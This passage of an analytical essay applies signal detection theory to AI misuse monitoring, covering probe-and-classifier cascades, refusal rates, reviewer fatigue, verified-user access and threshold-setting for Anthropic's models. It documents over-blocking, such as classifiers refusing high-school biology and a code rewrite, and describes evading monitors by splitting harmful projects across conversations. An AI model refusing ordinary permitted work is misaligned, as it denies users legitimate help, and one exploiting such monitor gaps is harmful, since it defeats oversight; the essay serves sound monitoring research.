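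In the final version, a linear probe on the model's internal activations scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the researchers estimate that such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. Scoring every token gives the probe thousands of chances to raise a false alarm in a long reply, so the researchers average the scores of neighboring tokens to make a single odd word unlikely to trigger a flag.

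If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits (logarithms of odds). Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent tests, which is the same as adding their logarithms. An average with nearly equal weights ranks exchanges almost as a sum would, so this formula is close to ideal for two independent, well-calibrated tests. It also uses the probe's score itself, not just whether the probe flagged the exchange.

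The researchers have some evidence that the two tests make different errors. Across about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract harmful information, the rankings produced by the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers. The researchers also set each system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, although the researchers had tuned the weights on the same attacks.

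The correlations show that the two tests miss different attacks. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, which limit precision when misuse is rare, because they come from attempts to obtain harmful material, not from ordinary traffic. Both tests were trained on similar synthetic data, so if the constitution classifies a harmless topic as harmful, both are likely to flag it.

### What the traffic figures show

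From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

These percentages limit how much the system can concentrate misuse. Even if the probe caught every harmful exchange, an escalated exchange would be only about 18 times as likely to be harmful as the average one, because the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, or about one eighteenth. The second stage can multiply that by at most 110, for a total of about 2,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, no more than 1 refusal in 5,000 would then be correct, however good the classifiers were. For half the refusals to be correct, the system could refuse at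 most 1 exchange in 5 million.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. But the two figures come from different AI models and different traffic, and the older one is an increase over the refusals that the model was already making. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers a fairer comparison, because the researchers also measured their own implementation of the older design:

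| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The final design refused more traffic than the two before it, but it held up best in attack tests and needed about an eighth of the compute of the earlier two-stage version. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4. The case for staging is therefore much stronger on saving compute than on reducing false alarms.

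Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes every refused query, whether it was flagged correctly or not.

If only 1 exchange in 10 million is harmful, almost none of the refusals are hits, and Anthropic's description is accurate enough. If many people try to extract dangerous information, perhaps just to test the system, a noticeable share of the refusals may be hits. In either case, the total refusal rate means that the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than 0.05% and that, if the hit rate is 95%, no more than about 1 exchange in 1,900 can be harmful. Someone has to read a sample of the refused exchanges to find out what share were harmful.

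### Human reviewers as another detector

An automatic refusal wastes a little of an innocent user's time. Closing an account or contacting the police does more harm if the flag is false, so a company has good reason to have a person review the flag first. The reviewer is another detector, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and can handle only a limited number of flags a day.

Fifty reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can read 4,800 a day. In the example, that is nearly all of the second monitor's flags if its errors are independent of the first monitor's, but only about a fortieth of them if the two share false alarms. When there are too many flags to read, reviewers should start with the highest scores, and leaving the rest unread has the same effect as raising the threshold.

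Suppose there are enough reviewers to read all 5,086 flags in the independent case. If they recognize 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they pass on 77 true flags and 250 false ones. Precision rises to 24%, which is high for a base rate of 1 in 10 million. But the reviewers have to stay alert even though only 1 in 60 of the flags they read is real.

Experiments on visual search suggest that this is difficult. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, as a stand-in for baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If the reviewers in the example also missed 30%, they would pass on 60 true flags instead of 77.

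In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that as targets became rarer, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. People had mainly changed their threshold, moving along the same ROC curve, and were still about as good at telling targets from other objects. Landy's formula for minimizing total errors gives the same adjustment, but it is the wrong one when a miss could be catastrophic. In the 2007 experiments, short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. AI companies could try something similar by adding known test cases to the review queue.

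Roden studied the effect of false alerts on a task closer to reviewing AI flags. Fifty-one participants judged simulated security alerts with the help of a handbook, which listed information such as typical travel times between the places where activity had occurred. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other, 96% were. (Roden calls these percentages "false alarm rates", but they are shares of the alerts, or one minus the precision.) The 50% group worked 39% faster and was more precise. The 96% group recognized almost every attack, compared with about 90% in the 50% group, and the two groups were about equally good at recognizing harmless alerts.

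The second group may have been just as careful as the first, despite its lower precision. If a reviewer recognizes 90% of attacks and wrongly escalates 20% of harmless alerts, the change in base rate alone lowers precision from 82% when half the alerts are real to 16% when 4% are.

The second group's high hit rate is only weak evidence against the low-prevalence effect. At 4% prevalence, even a hundred alerts would include only four attacks, and Roden had designed one event that every participant saw to be an obvious case for escalation. Participants also judged alerts one at a time from a short set of facts, so they could not overlook an attack the way a baggage screener can overlook a knife. An earlier experiment with malicious emails, which Roden reviews, did find that accuracy was lowest when attacks were rarest. Reading a long flagged conversation probably falls somewhere between judging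 these alerts and screening baggage, since the dangerous passage may be easy to miss.

Axelsson worries that people learn to ignore alarms, a separate problem known as alarm fatigue. According to research that Roden cites, operators respond less often, less accurately and more slowly as false alarms increase, and they tolerate false alarms only up to about half of all alarms. In typical intrusion detection systems, more than 90% of alerts are false. Roden, writing partly from personal experience, believes that security analysts grow comfortable with this rate, and that a steady supply of harmless alerts teaches them what normal activity looks like. A short experiment can't settle whether analysts become fatigued, because fatigue may take months to develop.

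A reviewer who reads only the flagged conversation is likely to repeat the monitor's errors, because a virologist's question can look alarming to both. A second reading of the same text is less useful than information from outside the conversation, such as the account's earlier requests or whether the sender works in a laboratory.

### Verified users

AI companies can also collect such information in advance. A verification program separates users who have shown a legitimate need for dual-use help from everyone else, so the company can apply a different monitor or threshold to each group.

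Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives life science professionals access to models whose safeguards are "more permissive for biology-related work". Its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and those who qualify get "reduced blocking classifiers".

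The split between general and restricted access is clearest in Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organizations. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on an earlier version, Fable 5, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design were still diverted. These requests are dual-use, and even a better classifier could not tell from the text alone whether they are harmful.

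OpenAI has a similar arrangement for selected institutions, the *Life science research special access program*. OpenAI considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use, then allows its models to give more detailed answers in dual-use areas. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

In the running example, suppose that 300,000 of the first monitor's 500,000 false flags, and 1 of its 95 true ones, come from people who could pass a verification check. If the operator verifies them all and stops flagging them, 94 true flags and 200,000 false ones remain. Precision rises only from 0.019% to 0.047%. The verified users benefit most, since they can make 300,000 more legitimate requests a day without interruption.

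An operator could instead keep flagging verified users but require stronger evidence. If verified users have a base rate 100 times lower than other users, a flag on them needs a likelihood ratio about 100 times higher to imply the same probability of misuse. This reasoning assumes that verified users do have a lower base rate, which depends on whom they are compared with. Verified virologists are presumably less likely to mean harm than strangers who ask equally detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. But they could be more likely than the general public to attempt an attack, because few other people have the skills for one. Checking someone's employer and laboratory can establish a legitimate use for the answers, but it cannot rule out a harmful one.

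The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who would presumably have passed most checks for restricted access. More recently, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked multiple accounts over such use (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Such research may have an innocent purpose, so these cases don't establish what the scientists intended, but they show that scientific training is a poor reason to stop monitoring someone.

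The monitor is looser for vetted insiders, so it has a lower hit rate for people who have more of the skills and equipment an attack requires. In the example, the operator lost only 1 of 95 true flags by exempting verified users, but the missed case could be more dangerous than many of the others.

Closer review after the fact can make up for some of this, and it is more practical for a small group of known customers than for the public. By default, Anthropic requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. An exception covers eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have "zero data retention", which means Anthropic does not store their prompts and replies. They can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic introduces a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic has no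 stored conversations to review if it later suspects one of these customers.

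## Setting the threshold when one miss could be catastrophic

However good the evidence, an operator still has to decide how much of it is enough to act on, and that depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let C_FA be the cost of acting against a harmless item, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that the item is harmful, given the monitor's score. Blocking the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, since blocking is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

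p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Surgeons who choose an extensive operation once the probability of malignancy reaches 10% are following the same rule with a ratio of 9 to 1.

Bayes' rule turns this into a setting for the monitor. The posterior odds must exceed C_FA / C_miss, so the operator should block when

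likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (C_FA / C_miss)

The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Lowering the threshold slightly makes the monitor flag a few more items. The slope at that threshold is the resulting increase in hit rate divided by the increase in false-alarm rate, which is the likelihood ratio of those items. As long as the slope is greater than the right-hand side, the extra hits outweigh the extra false alarms, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope equals the right-hand side.

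### Two guesses that decide the policy

Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 million is harmful and that a miss is 100 million times as bad as a false alarm. The two numbers cancel, so the slope is about 1. For the monitor in the running example, with a d′ of about 4.9 and equal-width normal curves, that puts the threshold halfway between the average harmless score and the average harmful one. The monitor then catches 99.3% of harmful conversations and blocks 0.68% of harmless ones, which is 6.8 million a day on a service with a billion conversations a day.

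Multiplying either number by 100 changes the slope by a factor of 100. The table shows what the same monitor should do if the guesses are wrong.

| Error in the guesses | Correct slope | Harmless conversations blocked a day | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 times too pessimistic | 10,000 | 7,300 | 73% |
| One 100 times too pessimistic | 100 | 340,000 | 94% |
| None | 1 | 6.8 million | 99.3% |
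| One 100 times too optimistic | 0.01 | 62 million | 99.97% |
| Both 100 times too optimistic | 0.0001 | 270 million | 99.999% |

Every row uses the same monitor, but the right policy could range from blocking almost nobody to blocking more than a quarter of all traffic.

Errors of this size are easy to make because nobody has measured how much damage an attack would do, or how likely a single chatbot answer is to make the difference between an attack and none. Say a false alarm wastes ten cents' worth of a user's time, so that a miss costs $10 million. Almost no single answer leads to a disaster, so the $10 million has to be an average. For example, the attack might do $1 trillion of damage, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that it happens because of this answer.

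The harm from a miss also depends on what else the attacker could use. If a textbook or another company's model gives the same answer, letting the request through adds very little risk, however terrible the attack. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account. The first of its four criteria is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak that takes them no further gets the lowest rating regardless of the other criteria. In the company's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software vulnerability in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

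### A threshold for each action

An operator can respond to a suspicious request in several ways, each of which harms an innocent user to a different degree. The figures below are invented, but the pattern would hold even if they changed a lot. Each action is compared with the milder one above it. For example, refusing costs an innocent user 90 cents more than giving a weaker model's answer, and prevents another $3 million of expected loss if the user is malicious. Refusing is therefore worthwhile when the probability that the user is malicious is above about 1 in 3.3 million.

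| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Expected loss prevented if the user is dangerous | Probability of misuse that justifies it | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a weaker model | $0.10 | $5 million | 1 in 50 million | 2 |
| Refuse | $1 | $8 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 30 |
| Close the account | $1,000 | $9 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
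| Report to the authorities | $100,000 | $10 million | 1 in 11 | 10 million |

At that base rate, an average flag from the example monitor, with its original likelihood ratio of 1,900, has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being correct. That is more than enough to justify refusing a request, but far too little to justify closing an account. A report to the police needs far stronger evidence than any one score can provide.

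Anthropic built the mildest of these actions into Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about a restricted topic, an older model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Because the fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive, it justifies a lower threshold. But it prevents less harm than a refusal, because a dangerous user still gets an answer from a capable model.

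The same flag disrupts some users more than others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the fallback is automatic in the company's own apps. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get a blocked request and a reason for the refusal, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. One threshold cannot be right for both groups, because a person chatting in the app gets slightly worse answers, while a developer who has left a long automated job running may find that it stopped.

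### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and answered by Opus instead. Anthropic calls requests that are probably benign but that its classifiers block anyway the "safety margin". In signal detection terms, a wider margin is a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the cybersecurity margin as much larger than in any earlier launch, so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests, though they would also block more benign ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets a request slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material.

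Anthropic gave several reasons for blocking so much biology. It had previously blocked a narrow set of queries related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and models had become better at practical science. It also feared that a skilled attacker would disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Each is a reason to think that a miss had become more harmful or more likely.

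Prelaunch tests gave this worry some support. In an exercise described in the system card, teams of one biologist and one specialist in language models used Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams finished in 16 hours, while graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and they only wrote plans. In a separate trial about catastrophic biological attacks, five teams used the model to write attack plans, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model and with "significant uncertainty".

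The remaining reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. When a false alarm sent a biologist's question to Opus, the biologist was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable back, and everyone outside biology and other restricted areas got the new model sooner. That is a good argument for a broad block at launch, but it weakens with each month the block remains, because the alternative is then a better classifier rather than a delay for everybody.

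### What it cost biologists

In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards on Fable 5 caused a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes programmers, lawyers and students of French, so it is a poor guide to the rate for people who work in biology.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how the launch classifier treated exam questions. It put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

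| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology in the test, but with only 15 questions in each, the difference could easily be chance. Even so, the classifier looks more like a filter for biology than a measure of danger. Such a filter can have a high hit rate, since people planning a biological attack do ask about biology, but it provides almost no information about which of the people asking about biology are dangerous.

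The classifier also affected work that was only loosely biological. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes preparing a detailed plan to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for analyzing genetic data, in a different programming language. Fable rejected the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted several other programs with Opus models, so this false alarm probably did little harm. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) mentions a worse problem, in which users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

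The greatest harm from false alarms may be the research they prevent. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of the company's drug design work about tenfold. If that holds for other laboratories, ten cents is far too low an estimate of the cost of diverting a drug researcher's question. Virologists and toxicologists also trigger the classifier repeatedly. A hundred false alarms spread across a hundred people are only annoying, but the same number can make the model useless for one virologist's job.

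### What an 85% reduction leaves out

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new examples for the August 2026 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the drop came from everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, which Fable could now answer.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't include the miss rate before or after the change. Without those rates, the 85% reduction could be explained by either a higher threshold or a better classifier. Suppose the classifier had a d′ of 3 and originally blocked 90% of harmless biology questions. Raising the threshold until it blocked 13.5%, an 85% reduction, would have increased the miss rate from roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 35. Retraining that raised d′ to about 5.4 could have achieved the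 same reduction without changing the miss rate.

The second case is probably closer to the truth, though an outsider can't be sure. Few people planning an attack need help with a cholesterol test, so the classifier can stop flagging such questions without losing many hits. Anthropic also kept the block on dual-use research, where requests are more likely to be dangerous.

The figure's meaning has also changed. In August it described all biology-related fallbacks, including correct flags. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, which excludes correct flags. Neither version is much use to a virologist, because Fable still diverts research questions.

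Changes to the cybersecurity classifiers are even harder to interpret. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change. The company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them, so some requests that were once correctly flagged are now acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also describes a wider safety margin, chosen because the model's cyber capabilities had grown. The cost rule recommends this, since a miss can do more harm when the model is more capable. Because Anthropic changed the threshold, the classifier and the definition of harm at about the same time, the 60% figure can't show how much each change contributed.

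An episode soon after the June launch shows that a company may consider more than harm to the public when it sets C_miss. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By the company's own reasoning about existing tools, these misses did the public almost no harm. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags routine programming more often. That trade is hard to justify by the damage from attacks alone, but it makes more sense if C_miss also includes the risk that a miss leads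 a government to restrict the model.

### Choosing without knowing the costs or the base rate

The Neyman–Pearson approach is one of several decision rules for people who can't fill in the formula. They set the highest false-alarm rate they can tolerate and catch as much misuse as possible within it. This requires no estimate of the base rate or of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but whoever picks the limit makes an implicit choice about both. The example monitor's original false-alarm rate of 0.05% corresponds to a slope of about 58. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, an operator who chooses that setting is acting as if a miss were about 170,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a useful check, because people who couldn't have named a ratio themselves may still recognize an absurd one.

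(The same monitor raises about 5,300 false flags for each true one at that base rate, but that is an average over all flags. The 170,000 applies to a conversation that only just crosses the threshold.)

An operator can instead set the highest miss rate it will tolerate and then minimize false alarms. Anthropic's launch policy for Fable 5 was close to this in spirit. However, a limit on misses is only as reliable as the operator's estimate of the miss rate, and that estimate is very poor for real attackers.

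A minimax rule chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. It gives unreasonable results when applied to every possible base rate, because the worst case for misses is that all users are attackers. If a miss is 100 million times as bad as a false alarm, the example monitor would have to block 77% of harmless conversations.

Minimax is more sensible when limited to a plausible range of base rates. If that range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, the worst case is 1 in 100,000, and minimax amounts to setting the threshold as if that were the true base rate. A less pessimistic version, minimax regret, compares each threshold with the one the operator would have chosen if they had known the base rate, and picks the threshold whose largest shortfall is smallest.

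| Rule | Harmless conversations blocked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson, with false alarms limited to 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Cost rule, with a base rate of 1 in 100 million | 0.68% | 99.3% |
| Minimax regret, 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 99.98% |
| Minimax, 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 99.99% |
| Minimax, any base rate | 77% | almost 100% |

Every rule except the one in the first row still requires the cost ratio, and the minimax results for a limited range depend heavily on where the range ends. An operator who widened it to 1 in 10,000 would block even more. These rules help an operator be cautious in a consistent way, but they don't replace the missing information.

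It often helps more to ask which decisions the missing information would change. Over the same range of base rates, the probability of misuse after an average flag from the example monitor, at its original threshold, is between about 1 in 530,000 and 1 in 54. Under the invented costs in the table of actions, the operator should refuse the request anywhere in that range, but should not report the user based on the flag alone. Only closing the account, which requires a probability of 1 in 1,000, depends on the unknown base rate, so the operator can refuse now and look for more evidence before deciding about the account. A tenfold error in the costs could put refusing or reporting in doubt too, so an operator should vary the costs in the same way.

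### Can tiny probabilities justify blocking anything?

Under the cost rule, the probability that justifies blocking a request shrinks toward zero as C_miss grows. Someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe could therefore use the rule to block any request, even a plainly innocuous one. Philosophers discuss a similar problem as "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, its expected value exceeds that of the wallet.

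The problem is less severe in ordinary cases than it looks. With the earlier figures, the chance that any one conversation enables a trillion-dollar attack is 1 in 10 trillion. But the service carries 365 billion conversations a year, so without a monitor the chance of an attack would be nearly 4% a year, which is an ordinary size of risk to guard against. It doesn't justify blocking every conversation, which would cost users $36.5 billion a year at ten cents each, the same as the expected loss from blocking none. With the threshold set at a slope of 1, the expected loss from misses is about $250 million a year, and false alarms cost about another $250 million. Blocking the low-scoring conversations too would cost far more than it saved, because they are so unlikely to be harmful.

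The objection does apply when the stakes are much larger. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might judge a catastrophe to be a million times worse. The correct slope would then be one in a million, and the monitor would block 63% of harmless conversations.

One reply is that blocking also carries tiny chances of huge losses. As Anthropic points out, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A request about a virus that might contribute to a pandemic might also contribute to stopping one, so anyone who counts future generations has to count them on both sides. Harmless requests are also far more numerous. If they outnumber harmful ones 100 million to one, the two sides balance when the average harmless request does a hundred-millionth as much good as a harmful one does damage. This reply shows that the calculation can go either way,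 but not that the two sides cancel, because a vaccine researcher whom the classifier turns away can use a weaker model and finish later, while the harm to an attack's victims can't be undone.

The harm from a miss is the damage that the model's reply would add. Answering the giraffe question only explains natural selection, which adds nothing to a weapon even if a terrorist asked, so the harm is zero however large the catastrophe. An operator who wants to block a topic because the stakes are extreme should therefore be able to describe how an answer would make the catastrophe more likely. Anthropic can do this for some virology but would struggle to do so for high-school biology. The better defense of blocking high-school biology at launch is that the classifier couldn't yet distinguish it from the dangerous virology.

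Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. For an AI company, a cut-off makes sense only if it applies to the policy as a whole. If the company applied a cut-off of one in a million to each conversation separately, it could dismiss the danger from every conversation, and in a year it would have dismissed a 4% chance of disaster.

The more practical reason to resist extreme conclusions is that the inputs become meaningless. The 63% figure depends on how often harmful requests look more innocent than the average harmless one, which nobody has the data to estimate, and the value of C_miss in that calculation is also invented. In such a case, an operator can limit the false-alarm rate and accept some risk of a miss without being careless about catastrophe. That limit is a better basis for policy than the product of two invented numbers because biologists and programmers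 can see it and dispute it.

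## What counts as one event, and when the text does not reveal intent

A limit on false alarms needs a unit, such as a message, a conversation or an account. The choice of unit rarely came up in the laboratories where signal detection theory developed, because the experimenter divided each session into trials, put a signal into some of them and asked for an answer after each one. AI traffic isn't divided into trials, so the operator has to choose the unit, and a different choice gives a different base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate for the same monitor.

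Computer security researchers ran into this problem in 1998, when Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic. The tests scored every network session as an attack or not. But some detectors examine single packets of data, and others can recognize an attack only after several sessions, when the scores for the earlier ones were already final. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that the right unit is the "body of information on which the system based its decision", which differs between detectors. McHugh also objected to charts of false alarms per day, because the same detector might raise ten to a hundred times as many on a faster network.

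Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that an operator should instead count false alarms by the task or request they interrupt, because they use up reviewers' time or disrupt someone's work. McHugh's unit is better for describing a detector, and Gao's for predicting how it will affect users. If a flag on any message can close an account, customers need to know the false-alarm rate per account.

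### How the unit changes the error rates

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. The chance that a harmless conversation of 200 messages gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%

It is only 2% for a conversation of 20 messages. The monitor therefore most bothers people who have long conversations, including programmers whose AI agents work through hundreds of steps.

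The next example measures one monitor's performance by message, conversation, account and group of accounts. In one month, each of a service's million accounts has 50 conversations of 20 messages. Ten accounts belong to attackers, who work in two groups of five. Four of each attacker's conversations are harmful, with five harmful messages in each. The monitor flags 30% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless ones, and a conversation, account or group counts as flagged if any message in it is flagged.

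| Unit | Harmful units | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200 of 1 billion | 1 in 5 million | 30% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Conversation | 40 of 50 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 83% | 2% | 0.003% |
| Account | 10 of 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 63% | 0.0016% |
| Group (most have one member) | 2 of about 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.0003% |

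All four rows describe the same million or so flags. The base rate is 50 times higher for accounts than for messages, but the false-alarm rate is more than 600 times higher, so precision is lower for accounts. The company could accurately report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message while flagging most of its customers every month.

Real errors are not independent, since a virologist's messages may trigger the monitor repeatedly while a poet's never do. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the false-flag rate per message only places the rate for a 200-message conversation between 0.1% and 20%. Clustering concentrates the false flags on a few users. Clustering also lowers the hit rates in the table, because an attacker whose wording gets past the monitor once may get past it in every message. The operator therefore has to measure false-flag and hit rates on whole conversations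 or accounts, and Gao notes that no amount of data on single messages can replace this.

In one of Gao's experiments, an AI agent attempted each task ten times after reading a message with planted instructions, and a probe predicted in which attempts the agent would carry out those instructions. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts. When Gao counted each task's ten attempts as one unit and set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% per unit, the probe caught none of the 38 units that contained a harmful attempt.

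Larger units also leave fewer independent examples to test on. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless units to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Another experiment had only 23 such units, although each task produced many recorded steps.

An operator can offset the compounding by raising the threshold for each message. If false alarms are independent across messages, a monitor that flags only 0.1% of harmless 200-message conversations can flag at most 1 harmless message in 200,000. With a d′ of 4.9, that would lower the monitor's hit rate per message from 96% to 69%.

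### Harm spread over several conversations

Some misuse is visible only when several requests are considered together. A person can split a harmful project into requests that look harmless individually, make each in a separate conversation, and combine the results elsewhere. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this on nine AI models with two harmful projects. The models supplied most of what the project needed in 19% of runs when the whole request came in one message, 26% when it came in stages within a conversation, and 37% when each stage had its own conversation. The effect varied between models, and two were hardly more vulnerable to split requests.

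Isak and Dressman then compared ways of detecting such projects. A language model that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of them, while their own system, Magnet, caught 75.0%. For Magnet, experts list the components that each type of attack requires. A language model checks which of these components the AI's replies in each conversation have supplied, and Magnet adds them to a running list for that user. It flags the user when the list covers a large enough share of the components for any one type of attack. Repeated requests and idle chat add nothing to the list, so they cannot dilute the evidence.

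Magnet's precision was about 95%, but its test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases. If half of the cases were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, there would be 35,000 false flags among a million users. The rate could rise over time because the list never gets shorter, and a chemist or security tester who used the service for years would gather components too. Magnet also detects only attacks its experts thought of.

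Magnet follows a single user ID. To treat a group of accounts as one unit, an operator would have to link them through identifiers such as payment details, devices or internet addresses. Isak and Dressman leave this linking to future work. Incorrect links would create new errors. For example, everyone in a university building may share an internet address, and a monitor that pooled their requests might find the components of an attack that none of them had planned.

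### Evidence that builds up over time

Flagging a conversation for its single worst message wastes information, because ten mildly suspicious messages may be stronger evidence than one alarming one. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to add up such evidence in the 1940s. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the operator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of successive observations. The test raises an alarm when the product reaches an upper limit and clears the source when it reaches a lower one. Between the limits, it waits for another observation. The limits follow from the error rates the operator wants:

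upper limit = hit rate / false-alarm rate

lower limit = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used this test to catch scanners, computers that probe a network for machines to attack. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts to connect fail. Suppose 80% of a legitimate visitor's attempts succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the visitor is a scanner by 4, and each success divides them by 4. For a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper limit is 99, and four failures in a row exceed it. On average, the test catches a scanner after 5.4 attempts.

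Sequential tests are useful when misuse is very rare because the likelihood ratios from successive attempts multiply. By the same formula, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1 in 10 million requires evidence 100,000 times stronger, but the test needs only about 19 attempts on average.

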